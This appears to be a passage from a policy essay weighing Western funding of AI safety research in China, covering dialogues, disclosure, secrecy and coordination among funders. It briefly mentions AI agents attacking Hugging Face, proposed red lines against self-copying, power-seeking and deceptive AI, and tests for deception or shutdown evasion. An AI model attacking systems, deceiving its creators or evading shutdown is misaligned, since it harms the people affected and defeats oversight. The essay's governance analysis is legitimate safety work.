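The best-documented option is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua helped to start and the nonprofit Safe AI Forum runs. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists meetings between Chinese and Western scientists in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. The London meeting followed in April 2026.

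The forum's budget is partly public. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, reports two grants to the forum totalling $1,167,513, made on Open Philanthropy's advice. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Together, these grants come to about $1.6 million, roughly 130 times what Sun raised.

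Each of the first four meetings produced a statement. In Beijing the scientists proposed red lines, including a ban on AI systems that can copy or improve themselves, seek power or deceive their creators. In Venice they added ways to enforce them, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Developers would have to show their own governments that a system would not cross a red line, and countries could require compliance with global standards for access to their markets. The Venice group also wanted safety authorities to set up incident reporting and contingency plans. It drafted its statement before presenting it to policy experts, including former heads of state.

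*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) quotes Zhang as saying that many governments, including China's, have used the statements as a reference in making policy. This is the strongest testimony for the dialogues, but Zhang co-founded them and does not name a policy. Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel for AI incidents two years after Venice, but that may not have resulted from the dialogues, because many other people had proposed one and OpenAI's agents had just attacked Hugging Face.

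Tsinghua has taken part openly despite Moskovitz's link to Anthropic, although the money went to a Western nonprofit and not to a Chinese laboratory.

Dialogues produce results slowly, if at all. By the time of the interview in Brookings' *From Geneva*, R. David Edelman had spent seven years in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, and the two governments were still only considering new official talks. Packard's grants for the International Dialogues each last 12 months, which is short for work that depends on people getting to know each other.

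Translation is cheaper and safer, but it adds less. Duff describes a Chinese summary of Amodei's essay that appeared one day after the original, without a foundation having to request it. A funder would do better to pay for translations of material that commercial media leave out, such as long technical standards, or for translation from Chinese into English.

### What the safeguards cost

Public disclosure costs almost no money. Epoch AI's *Funders*, for example, lists every donation of at least $70,000 to that research nonprofit, with dates and amounts. A group in China would need a lower threshold, since $12,000 from abroad can be as awkward as $120,000. The drawbacks are that critics read these lists, as the Bitcoin Policy Institute did, and that some good applicants would stay away.

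Publishing all results should reassure both governments, but it reduces researchers' access because companies dislike having their flaws exposed. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that even Anthropic and OpenAI only "nearly agreed" to stress-test each other's public models in 2026. A developer may accept publication more readily if it first gets a set period, perhaps 90 days, to fix a flaw. Researchers should also leave out details that would help an attacker.

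Funders can lower K by excluding some topics from their grants, and work on protocols and verification leaks the least. But a broad exclusion also stops useful work. For example, a ban on everything related to hacking would keep a group from installing known defences against hijacked agents. A narrow ban requires an expert to read each proposal and to check the project again whenever it changes.

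Screening partners means checking their military ties, their owners and the people who will use the results. If screening costs $25,000, it adds 5 per cent to a $500,000 grant but would have cost twice as much as Sun's whole project. Funders could share their findings so that small projects do not each need their own checks.

Joint funding, in which a Chinese donor or university pays part of the cost, makes it harder for officials in Beijing to call the project foreign. It does not ease concerns in Washington, and it gives the Chinese partner more say over the research. It increases total funding for safety work only if the partner's money would not have gone to such work anyway.

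An intermediary can supply legal status, accounts and knowledge of China. The Safe AI Forum began as a project under FAR.AI's legal umbrella and became independent in 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). Sun refused a similar arrangement because it would have meant registering as an American entity. An intermediary that charges 10 per cent takes $50,000 from a $500,000 grant. Using an intermediary also puts another name between donor and researcher, which can look like concealment. The intermediary may fail to get the records when they matter, as EcoHealth did.

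Safeguards can rescue a marginal grant. With a = 0.8 and a backlash risk of 10 per cent, the original example had a value of exactly zero. Suppose that excluding some topics halves K to 0.25, and that disclosure and publication reduce L from 20 to 15 but make developers more cautious, so that q falls to 0.27. The value becomes

0.8 × (2.7 − 0.25) − 0.10 × 15 = 0.46.

### Why secrecy is a bad bet

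Keeping a grant secret reduces the expected loss from a backlash only if it lowers the chance of one by a larger factor than it raises the damage. Suppose an openly announced grant has an 8 per cent chance of causing a backlash, with a loss of 20 units. If secrecy cut the chance to 5 per cent but doubled the loss to 40, the expected loss would rise from 1.6 to 2.0.

The damage would be greater because hiding a payment looks like an admission of wrongdoing. A researcher in Beijing who announced a grant with the university's approval could cite that approval, but one who hid it would have to explain the secrecy to the security services. Colleagues with no foreign money would also come under suspicion. In Washington, a congressional committee would ask what else the foundation had failed to disclose.

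The risk of exposure also grows over time. If a hidden grant has a 2 per cent chance of coming to light each year, the chance over ten years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. If exposure always led to a backlash, the expected loss would be more than 7. American private foundations must list their grants in public tax filings, so many could hide a grant only by routing the money through someone else.

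A funder can still protect people's privacy. It can publish the institution, the amount and the purpose without naming every doctoral student on the project, as long as the university and any authority with a right to know have the names.

### Who should decide

A bad grant does most of its political harm to researchers in China, other foundations and their American grantees, rather than to the donor. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) analyses this kind of situation, in which several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and all of them want what is best for the group. If each acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is good for the group, because one overly optimistic person is enough.

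Suppose nine foundations consider a grant that would do more harm than good, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. The chance that at least one of them pays for it is

1 − 0.9⁹ = 61%.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this with the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. A foundation that finds itself alone in wanting to fund a Chinese laboratory should likewise ask what the others know, and lower its estimate of the grant's value. Some of the others may never have looked at the proposal, though, in which case their silence is not evidence against it.

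Giving every foundation a veto creates the opposite problem. If the grant is good and each of the nine has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly opposing it, the chance that at least one blocks it is also 61 per cent. In practice it would be higher, because foundations with large policy programmes in Washington would probably refuse nearly everything. They have the most to lose from a scandal and little to gain from better safeguards at a Chinese company.

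Bostrom and colleagues favour a "principle of conformity", under which people give weight to what the rest of the group thinks before acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that acting without general consent usually does good, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. The reply is strongest for small, reversible steps. No committee had to approve Sun's $12,000, and requiring approval would probably have killed the project. A $5 million programme with a state-backed laboratory is different, because a scandal over it could block everyone else's efforts.

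For large grants, majority opinion is a reasonable compromise. But the nine foundations share advisers and read the same forums, so the chance that five or more are wrong about the same grant is much higher than it would be if their mistakes were independent (below 0.1 per cent). Asking a few people outside that circle, such as a China lawyer and a former official, would help more than adding a tenth foundation.

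A funder could send other funders a short description of any grant above $100,000, allow 30 days for written objections and go ahead unless most of them object. A foundation worried about its reputation could ask for a different donor to pay, but could not stop the project. The proposed recipients and each researcher named on the grant should have a veto, because they are the ones who could lose their jobs or permission to travel.

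### Not funding, or leaving it to Chinese donors

Not funding work in China has a value of zero only if the money would otherwise go unspent. If the same sum spent on safety research at home had a value of 0.5 on the table's scale, the evaluator would be clearly better, dialogues and the Singapore programme would be slightly better, and a university laboratory would be equally good. If the backlash risks were also twice as high, research at home would be better than every option in the table.

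A funder could also wait. After a year of talks between the two governments, the funder would know more about how each treats private contacts. But Chinese developers would release several more open-weight models in that time.

Chinese donors would avoid most of the risk of political backlash. If one of them funded the original example with a = 0.8, and the backlash risk fell from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the value would rise from zero to 1.8. The value would still be 1.0 if the chance of adoption were only 0.2, perhaps because the donor steered the work towards something less useful. The same project is therefore worth more with a Chinese donor, if one can be found.

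Chinese donors seem to prefer famous universities and uncontroversial subjects. Few would want to be known for funding research into when to halt AI development.

A foreign funder could leave the respectable subjects to Chinese funders and pay only for a first round of tests for deception or shutdown evasion. If it published the budget with the results, a Chinese dean or donor could see that a useful evaluation cost, say, $200,000, and decide whether to pay for the next one.
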